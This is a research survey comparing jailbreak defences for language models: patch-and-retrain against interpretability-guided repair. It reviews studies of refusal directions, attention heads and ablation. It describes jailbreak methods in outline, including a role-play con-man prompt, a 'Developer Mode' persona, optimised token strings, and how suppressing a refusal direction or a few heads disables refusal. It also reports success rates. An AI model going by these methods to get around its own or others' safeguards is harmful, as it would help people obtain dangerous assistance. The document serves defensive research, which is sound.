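# Jailbreak defence: does tracing the mechanism work better than patching and retraining?

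## Two ways to respond to a jailbreak, and how to compare them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. The input may be a single prompt, a long conversation, or a string of odd characters that a program found by search. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a notice from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model impervious to jailbreaks, so developers need a way to respond when someone finds a new one.

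There are two broad ways to respond to a jailbreak. Patch-and-retrain means training the model, or a filter around it, on examples of the attack without first establishing why the attack works. A diagnosis-guided defence uses a tested explanation of what jailbreaks change inside the model to repair that change. We can compare the two by how well they protect against attacks that nobody has seen yet, how much computing they need, and how much delay and harm to ordinary use they cause.

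### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer first trains it on a very large body of text, a good part of which describes how to do harmful things. In refusal training, which comes afterwards, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people compare safe and unsafe answers, and adjusts the model until a refusal is the likely continuation of a harmful request.

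Refusal training applies only to the model's output. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that this is why attackers get around it so easily. On their account, the training gives the model internal states that lead to a refusal but leaves in place the states that lead to a harmful answer, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them.

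"Internal state" has a fairly concrete meaning here. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the step at layer *l* as

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *h*ₗ₋₁ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, *a*ₗ is what the attention module adds (information from other tokens in the text) and *m*ₗ is what a second module adds by processing that token's vector on its own. The result, *h*ₗ, is the token's activation at that layer. For refusal, Yu and colleagues look at the last token of the user's message, because by then the model has read the whole request and is about to start its answer. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different activations at that point, and the direction that separates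 them, the refusal direction, partly controls whether the model refuses.

### One incident, two repairs

Suppose a chat assistant refuses to explain how to steal someone's identity. A user then asks it to play a retired con man teaching an apprentice in a stage play, and the assistant explains how. The user posts the prompt on a forum. By evening the developer has a few hundred conversations that use the same approach.

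To patch and retrain, engineers gather those conversations and have another model write a few thousand variations, with other characters and other crimes. They attach a refusal to each one, add some harmless role-play so that the assistant does not learn to refuse all fiction, and train the model further on the mixture. Alternatively, they leave the model unchanged and retrain a guard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts, replies or both. Nobody has to know why the con man prompt worked, which makes this route convenient but also makes it hard to tell what the training has taught. It may be something about disguised requests, or only something about con men and stage plays. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak filter, makes the general point that a defence can do well on attacks that resemble its training data and still lag behind new kinds of prompt.

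Something close to this happened in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The model was offline from June 12, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported its return on July 1. Those 19 days are a poor measure of how long retraining takes, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model in response to a US export-control order and had to wait for the government to lift it.

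On the other route, the engineers first run the plain request and the con-man version through the model, record the activations at every layer, and look for where they differ. Suppose that in the middle layers the plain request has a strong component along the refusal direction and the role-play version has almost none. This is only a correlation so far, because the two prompts also differ in length, tone and much else. The engineers therefore run the role-play prompt again and add the missing component back. If the assistant now refuses, the loss of that component was at least part of why the jailbreak worked. If it still plays the con man, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and they have lost a day or a week. They can also remove the component while running the plain request (an ablation) to see whether the refusal disappears.

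If a cause passes these tests, defenders can train the model to refuse even when the component is missing. They can also detect when it is missing with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, or push the activations back while the model is running, which is called steering.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives the usual argument for tracing the mechanism, which is that attackers can find working jailbreaks by trial and error, while defenders do not know why the attacks succeed. This argument holds only if different attacks share causes. If a prompt written in cipher and a prompt about a con man both work by weakening the same component, one repair covers both, even if only one has been reported. If every attack has its own cause, diagnosing the con man prompt takes more work than patching it and still fixes only that attack.

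### A scale of defences

Most published defences fall somewhere between these two routes, and it helps to order them by how much diagnosis they use.

Retraining on attack prompts does not involve tracing the mechanism behind a jailbreak. The prompts may come from user reports or from an attack program that runs during training. R2D2, a method from 2024, keeps updating a pool of machine-optimised attack prompts while the model learns to refuse them. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model to behave well on inputs or internal states that someone has altered to make it fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training against diverse attacks "a standard but flawed defense".

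Latent adversarial training searches for attacks in the model's activations instead of in the wording of prompts. A program computes the change to the activations that would make a harmful answer most likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite that change. This can cover internal states that no known prompt produces. It still doesn't explain what real attacks do, and it may defend against some states that no prompt could produce.

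Representation rerouting, the training method behind "circuit breakers", pushes the activations that accompany harmful output away from their original direction, whatever the prompt. The developer therefore needs examples of harmful output but no theory of how any attack works. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a roughly comparable defence, a detector that uses the model's intermediate layers to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Its designers built it from harmless and openly malicious prompts, without any real jailbreaks.

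Defences at the far end train or steer on a traced cause. Yu and colleagues first found evidence that four different attacks weaken the same refusal direction. They then ablated that direction while training models to refuse harmful requests, a method they call ReFAT.

ReFAT is also adversarial training by any ordinary definition, so "interpretability or adversarial training?" is a false choice. ReFAT differs from R2D2 in how the developer chose what to train against. ReFAT's developers used diagnosis, while R2D2's used brute search.

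Circuit breakers are harder to place on the scale because both camps can claim them. Zou and colleagues present the method as an alternative to refusal training and adversarial training, and a supporter of diagnosis can add that it works on the inside of the model. A supporter of retraining can answer that it is further training on a collection of bad examples. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, apparently this one, among ways of scaling up adversarial training. It seems fairest to put the method in the middle of the scale. Probes are hard to place for the same reason. A probe reads activations, but if engineers train it on recent jailbreaks without knowing what those jailbreaks change in the model, they are patching and retraining in a different part of the system.

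### Three grades of "unseen"

Nearly every paper on jailbreak defence reports good results on unseen attacks, and the word covers at least three different things.

The easiest grade is a new prompt that uses a known attack. For example, the developer has trained the model on the con man prompt, and the next user asks for a retired burglar instead. This is still a harder test than repeating the original prompt. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact wordings in circulation. They write that the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt. By "mechanism" they mean the trick behind the prompt, which need not correspond to any one cause inside the model.

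A new attack family is a harder test. A defence meets this grade if it stops a family that its developer left entirely out of the training data. *TERM* (2026), another defence proposal, tests against seven families, including personas, encoded instructions and token strings optimised by a program. The boundaries between families are somewhat arbitrary, since researchers sort attacks by how the text looks. Diagnosis in effect assumes that families which look different work the same way inside the model.

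*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) shows how far apart these two grades can be. Luo and Han sent three well-known persona prompts to six models, with five tries per harmful request. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, each persona succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests, compared with 58% for the same requests sent plainly. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the personas succeeded on only 0% or 1% of requests, less often than the plain requests (7% and 5%). Luo and Han think the likely reason is safety training against fixed personas. If they are right, patch-and-retrain has largely stopped the oldest kind of role-play jailbreak. But a template from another family, which disguises the request, still succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, though with 36 tries instead of five.

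The hardest grade of test is an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence. Many tests that look severe are not adaptive. Zou and colleagues, for instance, tested probes as well as circuit breakers, and noted that the attackers in the probe tests did not know about the probe or optimise against it. Timm and colleagues left out every method that searches repeatedly against the live model, because such attacks are more complex and take more resources. Their results therefore cover only fixed attacks, and a model that passes may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

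### What to measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests made using a given attack that get an answer a judge rates as harmful. Comparing defences requires measuring ASR at each grade of "unseen", because a defence can do very well on new prompts from a known attack and badly on everything else.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one family of attacks at 96.0% with a judge that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and at 2.7% with a language model that also checks whether the reply is specific and convincing. Many of the replies counted as successes were useless to an attacker. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

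The number of tries matters as much. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries. Comparing ASRs from different studies is therefore of little use unless every defence was tested with the same attacks, judge and number of tries.

Every attack success rate (ASR) has to be reported alongside over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. To see why, suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 jailbreak attempts in a day, and its developer can use one of two filters or refuse every request.

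| | ASR | Over-refusal | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 100,000 |
| Filter A | 2% | 5% | 2 | 5,000 |
| Filter B | 10% | 0.5% | 10 | 500 |

Judged on ASR alone, the best defence is the one that makes the service useless. Filter A looks five times as safe as Filter B, but it stops eight more jailbreaks by turning away 4,500 more harmless requests, or about 560 for each extra jailbreak stopped. That trade-off would be absurd for a cooking assistant, but it might be worthwhile for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. A low ASR on biology at launch would have shown mainly that the model was not answering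 biology questions. By August, Anthropic had retrained the classifier, which cut those diversions by about 85%.

XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, uses harmless prompts that look risky, so a model that refuses a fifth of them will refuse a far smaller share of ordinary prompts.

A defence can also reduce capability and take compute and time. Yu and colleagues report capability and compute in one table with ASR and over-refusal, and their figures for R2D2 on Mistral-7B show a trade-off between these measures. The ASR of an automated search attack fell from 63.5% to 22.7%, but compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts also fell, from 92.4% to 80.0%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.9 to 57.2. The training took 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model over a text), compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. These 2024 results are for a small open model,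 so they are weak evidence of how well today's systems resist attack, but the same measures apply to any defence.

That table omits how long it takes to get a fix live, which may matter most to a developer when a jailbreak is spreading on a forum. Diagnosis is slower because it adds an investigation of unknown length before any training can start. The delay matters less if the developer ships a crude patch on the first day and then looks for the cause. Diagnosis is then worth the effort only if it adds enough protection beyond the patch, chiefly against the two harder grades of attack.

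## Causal studies: do different jailbreaks share one internal cause?

The case for tracing the mechanism rests on the hypothesis that different jailbreaks, such as a role-play and a string of machine-generated gibberish, succeed by producing the same change inside the model. Researchers have tested this mostly on small open models, since reading and altering activations requires access to the model's internals. They found that many attacks end in a similar internal state but seem to reach it in different ways, which supports a weaker claim than the early work made.

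### Measuring and altering the refusal direction

Most of these studies find the refusal direction by taking a difference in means. Researchers run a set *H* of harmful requests and a set *B* of harmless ones through the model, record the activation *h*ₗ(*x*) for each request *x* at layer *l*, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

*r*ₗ = (1/|*H*|) Σ_{*x* in *H*} *h*ₗ(*x*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ_{*x* in *B*} *h*ₗ(*x*)

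Here |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of requests in the two sets. Yu and colleagues took the method from earlier work by Arditi and others, and used 500 requests in each set. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single requests, such as their topic, but keeps any systematic difference between the two sets, which may include more than harmfulness.

Let *u* be *r*ₗ scaled to length 1. The product *u* · *h* is then a single number, the activation's score along the refusal direction. Suppose that at some layer plain harmful requests score 8 on average and harmless ones score 1, while the con man prompt scores 2. Researchers can overwrite the score and leave the rest of the activation alone:

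*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

The middle term removes the current score, and the last term adds a chosen value, *c*. In ablation, the researcher gives a harmful request the score of a harmless one, so *c* is 1 in the example. Many studies use zero instead, but Yu and colleagues found in small early tests that zeroing the score made the model perform noticeably worse. In restoration, the researcher gives the jailbreak prompt the score that plain harmful requests normally have, so *c* is 8.

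Ablation and restoration support different conclusions. If ablating a component makes the model answer a plain harmful request, losing that component is sufficient for a jailbreak, although the con man prompt may still work in some other way. If restoring the component makes the model refuse the con man prompt, its loss was necessary for that jailbreak. The shared-cause hypothesis requires evidence of necessity across many attacks, which is the hardest kind to get.

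### The early claim of a universal mechanism

Yu and colleagues made the boldest early claim for a shared cause in 2024, when they described a universal mechanism behind adversarial attacks. They tested three open models against four attacks: a program that searches for a string of tokens to append to the prompt, a second language model that rewrites the prompt, a genetic algorithm, and a fixed set of human-written templates.

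They started with 400 harmful requests and, for each attack, kept those it had turned into a working jailbreak. They then averaged the shift in activations from the plain requests to the jailbreaks for each attack. They compared this average shift with the reversed refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. All four shifts lined up with the reversed direction much better than with a random one at every layer except the earliest.

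This part of the analysis is correlational, and the choice of sample partly guarantees the result. Yu and colleagues averaged only over successful attacks, so the model had answered every attacked prompt in the sample, whereas it normally refuses the same prompts without the attack. If the direction tracks whether the model is about to refuse, the average had to move towards compliance regardless of how the attacks worked.

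The restoration test is more informative. Yu and colleagues took the successful jailbreak prompts and reset their refusal score to the average for the original requests. The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply for all four attacks, without reducing the quality of the model's text. This is evidence that these jailbreaks need a lowered refusal score to work. It is still the most direct support for the shared-cause hypothesis, though it covers only four attacks on models that are now two years old.

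Later studies have repeated the correlational finding more often than the restoration experiment. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked decline in similarity to the refusal direction when a model reads jailbreak prompts. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six attacks cut the direction's activation by up to 83% compared with plain harmful requests. They also ablated the direction in four models, and the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests rose sharply in each. Ablating the direction is therefore enough to break refusal, and real attacks weaken the direction's activation. But neither result shows that the attacks would have failed if the direction had kept its normal strength.

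### One attack's vector against another attack

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied this question without starting from the refusal direction. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference between a request's activations with and without the jailbreak. If different attacks work in a similar way, subtracting one type's vector should also stop the other types.

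Subtracting a jailbreak vector stopped most of the jailbreaks. The test prompts were 20 jailbreaks of each type that had already worked, so the ASR started at 100%. Subtracting a vector lowered the average across all types to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model, while a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. Even the vector from machine-optimised gibberish brought it to 0% on the three models where Ball and colleagues could build one. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests raised the ASR. On Vicuna 13B it reached 34% to 83%, compared with 3% for a random vector.

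Subtracting a vector is less selective than restoring a score, though. Restoring a score affects only attacks that changed it, whereas subtracting a vector shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount, and a large enough shift towards refusal may stop a jailbreak however it worked. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Pushing activations along any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in nearly the same proportions. If a push along the direction for unanswerable questions also blocks harmful requests, then blocking a jailbreak this way reveals little about how it worked.

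Ball and colleagues were fairly careful, writing in the version published in March 2026 that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". The vectors had cosine similarities of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, which suggests that they share a component but also differ substantially.

Ball and colleagues also tested one candidate for that mechanism, that jailbreaks make the request register as less harmful. On most models, successful jailbreaks did weaken the signal of harm at the end of the prompt, but the size of the drop did not match how often a jailbreak succeeded. On Qwen1.5 14B, one persona prompt had an attack success rate of 97% with a comparatively small drop. On MPT 7B, the effect was much weaker overall. They call this part of their work correlational and suggest that jailbreaks may have other ways to succeed.

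### A shared final step

Whether jailbreaks share one internal cause depends a good deal on what the refusal direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's text with activations just after the fixed tokens that a chat program adds to mark the end of the user's turn. At the first point, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the second, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, even when the request was harmless.

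Zhao and colleagues computed one direction at each point, then tested whether the two directions encode the same thing. They appended a question to each prompt, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless prompt the right answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the model switched to "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, it generally still answered "No". If both directions encoded harmfulness, both pushes should have produced "Certainly".

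Most earlier studies, including the one by Yu and colleagues, measured the refusal direction at the second point. Yu and colleagues interpreted its suppression as making a harmful request look less dangerous. Zhao and colleagues object that jailbreaks and harmless prompts may look alike at this point only because the model is about to answer both. On that reading, the common change that Yu and colleagues found is the last step before compliance, and almost any successful attack would show it. The change alone would therefore not show which earlier mechanism an attack used, or which one a defence should fix.

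This objection also applies to the harm signal that Ball and colleagues measured at the end-of-instruction marker. They were aware of the problem and repeated the analysis with an average over all the prompt's tokens. The pattern still appeared, but it was weaker on every model except MPT 7B.

Zhao and colleagues measured both directions under attack and found that the effect varied with the type of attack. Optimised token strings and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harm signal remained high in some cases. Persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request as an argument, sometimes lowered the harm signal itself. A detector that uses only the harm signal should therefore catch optimised strings and templates more often than persuasion. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector and tested it on three models, where it flagged 91% to 100% of successful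 jailbreaks that used optimised strings and 42% to 75% of those that used persuasion. Templates fit the prediction less well, since the detector caught all of them on two models but only 54% on the third.

*HARC* (2026) found a similar separation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers, and the general structure appeared in five model families. *HARC* hypothesises that, because of this separation, certain jailbreaks can suppress refusal while leaving the signal of harm in place.

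A shared final step is still useful to a defender. A method that keeps refusal working when this step fails could cover many attacks, and several training methods try to do this. But such a method does not address the attacks' separate causes, so an attack that weakens the model's signal that a request is harmful may still get through.

### Which parts of the model an attack disables

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* looks earlier in the computation, at attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention module. The researchers traced the refusal direction backwards from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B to see how much each head contributed to it. They then compared the heads' output on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks.

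In each model, about 20 heads, most of them in the first four layers, responded to plain harmful requests but largely stopped responding under attack. A second group of 17 to 19 heads, mainly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the jailbreak than to the plain request. The researchers broke each head's output down by token and found that the two groups responded in much the same way to the harmful request itself, but differently to the words of the attack template.

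To test causation, the researchers suppressed heads from the first group while the model processed plain harmful requests, which it normally refused. Suppressing eight heads raised the ASR to 95% on Llama-3-8B and 82% on Llama-2-7B. Suppressing the whole group raised it to 99.5% and 84%, while suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads produced only 4% and 10%. Suppressing these few heads is therefore enough to cause something that looks like a jailbreak. The researchers don't claim that it is necessary, and they say that real attacks may also use other pathways. Restoring these heads' activity during a real attack would be a more useful test for a defender.

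They also suppressed the heads that stay active, this time during jailbreaks. Average activation across the middle layers fell by 14% on Llama-3-8B and 18% on Llama-2-7B, so these heads supply part of the surviving signal and other components probably supply the rest. Even before this suppression, activation on Llama-2-7B under attack was only 56% of its level for plain harmful requests.

Both models resist most known attacks, so about 10,000 attack prompts gave the researchers only 378 usable pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. In each pair, the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. The researchers' account is therefore based on the few attacks that succeeded, which may not be typical of all jailbreaks.

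The surviving signal could be used for a defence that needs no retraining. The researchers built a detector that picks out the parts of the model that respond differently to harmful and harmless text, adds up the strongest responses to a prompt, and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. On Llama-3-8B, the detector had an F1 score of 0.888 across ten benchmarks. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. WildGuard, a guard classifier trained for the task, scored 0.880. On six other models the detector scored between 0.752 and 0.860, all below WildGuard.

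The gain over the model's own refusals was much larger. On one benchmark of adversarial prompts, Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.270 to 0.976, though the prompts were fixed and nobody had written them to fool the detector. The detector is also only partly a product of the diagnosis. The behaviour of the two groups of heads helps explain why it works but did not determine its design, which draws on many more components.

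### Several ways to switch refusal off

The early work treated refusal as a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for other directions that make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when ablated, with little effect on anything else. They found cone-shaped regions of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested.

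Finding many directions doesn't prove that there are many mechanisms, because the directions may all feed into the same computation. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that ablating one direction often weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the similarity between the model's activations and the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard, at least approximately, and still controlled refusal to some extent. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four or more it was higher than when they ablated the ordinary difference-in-means direction.

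The researchers also found that text alone can suppress one of the independent directions. Prompts optimised to do this jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but they were also optimised to get a harmful answer, so this is weak evidence that suppressing the direction caused the jailbreaks.

The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues found are weaker evidence against the shared-cause hypothesis than they first appear. Ablating the direction for safety refusals largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The model still refused other kinds of request, such as incomplete questions or ones that treat it as a person, roughly 30% to 50% of the time, but a jailbreak doesn't need to overcome those refusals.

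Coalson and Hong found that, in the four models they tested, ablating one direction was enough to disable refusal, whatever other features existed. They call such refusal "fail-open". Having several independent directions therefore didn't make the models safer, because the others didn't preserve refusal when one was suppressed. An attacker needs to find only one working direction, so a defender may have to protect them all. Repairing the direction that one jailbreak exploits could leave others open to attack.

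### Causes that vary with the attack and the prompt

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence against a single cause in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a prompt's last token whether the prompt would succeed. On new prompts that used methods from the training data, the probes were at least 70% accurate on all five models and more than 80% accurate on three.

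They then took the ten most successful attacks, trained a probe on nine and tested it on the tenth. If every successful jailbreak produced the same internal pattern at the end of the prompt, the probe should have detected the tenth. Accuracy was often worse than random guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. Only Mistral's model, which had no safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results.

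This is still a test of correlation. A probe learns whatever cue best separates its training examples, so it may miss a subtler cue shared by all ten attacks if one peculiar to the nine separates them better. Kirch and colleagues also tested for causation by using their probes to alter the model's activations. They could make the model comply more or less often, and the effects were larger and more reliable with probes that can learn curved boundaries than with those limited to a single direction. This shows that the features the probes found affect compliance, but leaves open whether a better probe would find one common to all ten attacks.

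Kirch and colleagues found that probes transfer badly between attacks, while Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors transfer well. Both results could hold if attacks take different routes to a common final step. Intervening at that step would then stop most attacks, but a probe trained on some routes might miss an attack that takes another.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, ask why one particular prompt worked instead of looking for a general cause. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a few directions that people can often label, for example as "harmless questions about code".

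LOCA first pairs the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping tokens in the plain one so that the lengths match. It then estimates how much each possible change would help. For token *i* and labelled direction *v*, the estimate is

*d*(*i*, *v*) = (∇KL · *v*) × ((*h*_plain − *h*_jailbreak) · *v*)

KL measures how much the model's probabilities for its first output token differ between the jailbreak and the plain request. The first factor is how quickly that gap grows as the jailbreak's activation moves along *v*. The second is how far the activation would have to move to match the plain request. LOCA makes the change with the most negative value, which should close the gap most. It then recalculates everything, because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats.

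On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with about six changes on average, and when applied at layer 7 it succeeded on every test prompt. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, usually failed even after 20 changes. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, LOCA needed about nine changes and succeeded from layer 36 onwards.

In one case, a persona prompt told Llama that it was running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asked how to get firearms illegally. Strengthening a direction that is active on harmful requests and weakening one that is active on harmless coding requests, both at layer 11, restored the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had suppressed the first direction and made the request resemble an ordinary programming task. A repair aimed only at the refusal direction would address only one of these two effects.

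At layer 3, the same prompt needed five changes and the explanation was less clear. The last change strengthened a direction that normally accompanies harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that direction, and describe interpreting the early layers as slow and error-prone. An engineer interpreting these layers during an incident would have the same trouble.

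LOCA provides evidence of sufficiency, since its changes are enough to restore the start of a refusal on a given prompt. Its usual test checks only whether the first output token matches that of the original refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja report cases where this is misleading. The method also picks the change that looks best at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. The figure of six is a count per prompt and doesn't measure how much the six changes for one jailbreak overlap with those for another, which a developer would need to know before building a general repair.

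Changes of register are a further difficulty. *CodeMimicry* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks written as computer code produced activations close to those of harmless code, while failed ones formed a separate cluster. This is only a correlation in one model, but it fits the Developer Mode case, where resemblance to harmless code seemed to help the attack. There is less evidence on changes of language. Ball and colleagues included a jailbreak that asks a question in English and demands the answer in Italian. On MPT 7B, subtracting this jailbreak's vector left an average ASR of 7% across attack types, so it shared something with the other attacks. However, Italian is common in training data, and the result may not hold for a language that is rare in that data.

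### Reasoning models and larger models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so refusal can also depend on that reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests it normally refuses. They pushed its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning.

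| Push away from refusal | Reasoning text | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh during the push | 94% |
| No | Taken from the run with the push | 48% |

Pushing the activations failed on most requests when the original reasoning was kept, so the reasoning helped to sustain the refusal. In the last row, altering the reasoning without pushing the activations got the model to answer almost half the requests. Either change can therefore cause a jailbreak without the other, but not reliably. Engineers who looked only at the activations after the user's message could miss a failure that begins in the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested one small model, and the automatic classifier they used to tell refusals from answers agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

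Two other studies trace refusal in reasoning models to particular attention heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) links a sudden drop in the refusal signal to a small fraction of heads that work against refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies heads that support refusal in models with an optional thinking mode. Removing these heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did, and the most influential ones were in the lower layers, roughly where *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* places the heads that jailbreaks suppress. The two reasoning-model studies examine how refusal works or breaks down in general, but they do not compare one jailbreak with another.

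There are few causal results for models above 14 billion parameters, and those for Gemma-3-27B are among them. The attention-head researchers also tried Llama-3-70B, but so few attacks succeeded that they treat the analysis as supplementary. Wollschläger and colleagues found that within the Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models could support refusal cones with more dimensions. If this trend continues, attackers may have more ways to switch off refusal in a large model than in the small models where researchers have looked for a common cause.

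## Controlled comparisons: training on the diagnosed weakness against ordinary adversarial training

If many jailbreaks ultimately weaken the same refusal direction, a developer can train the model to refuse without that direction, and may not need to search for attacks. Three published methods, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment, do this. Their developers have compared them with ordinary adversarial training on the same models and under the same attacks. The diagnosis-guided methods use far less compute per training step. The best of them refuses fewer harmless requests than the best ordinary method, but it is unclear whether it also stops more jailbreaks, because the measured difference is small and depends on a single attack.

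### Searching for attacks during training

The simplest form of patch-and-retrain uses attacks that people have already collected. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment on how well this transfers. They trained AlphaSteer, a defence that learns from examples how to push a model's activations towards refusal, for Mistral-7B, using a growing list of attack families. One test attack was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The scores below measure how harmful and specific the replies to PAIR were.

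| Attack families in the training data | Harmfulness score under PAIR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 62.9% |
| One | 38.5% |
| Two | 37.5% |
| Three | 35.7% |
| All six, including PAIR | 7.8% |

The first family helped, but the second and third added very little, and the defence became strong against PAIR only after training on PAIR.

Adversarial training instead generates its own attacks, aimed at the model as it stands at each step. Yu and colleagues write the goal as

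max over *θ* of E[ min over *δ* in *T* of *z*(*θ*, *x*, *δ*) ]

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for a harmful request, *δ* for an alteration chosen from an allowed set *T*, and E for the average over requests. The score *z* measures how strongly the altered model leans towards refusing the request rather than answering it. The inner part searches for the alteration that lowers *z* the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Adversarial training methods differ mainly in what they alter and how they search for the alteration.

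At each training step, R2D2 uses a search program called GCG to alter the text of the attack strings in its pool of prompts, to try to make them more effective against the current model. It then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Text consists of separate tokens, so GCG can't change a string by a small amount. It has to swap whole tokens and run the model on many candidates to find out which swaps help, and this makes R2D2 very slow.

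Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. A vector can change by any amount, so the program can calculate which small change would most encourage a harmful answer. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats. The developer then trains the model to refuse when given the altered embeddings, which need not match any real text.

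Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs the same kind of search in the activations of later layers. It is the most useful comparison for the diagnosis-guided methods because it works on the same activations but is not given a direction to attack.

### Training without the refusal direction

ReFAT skips the search and always removes the refusal direction. Training changes the model's activations, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. About half the time, it subtracts the direction from the activations of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The rest of the time, it trains on harmful requests with their activations unaltered. It never alters the activations of harmless requests. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

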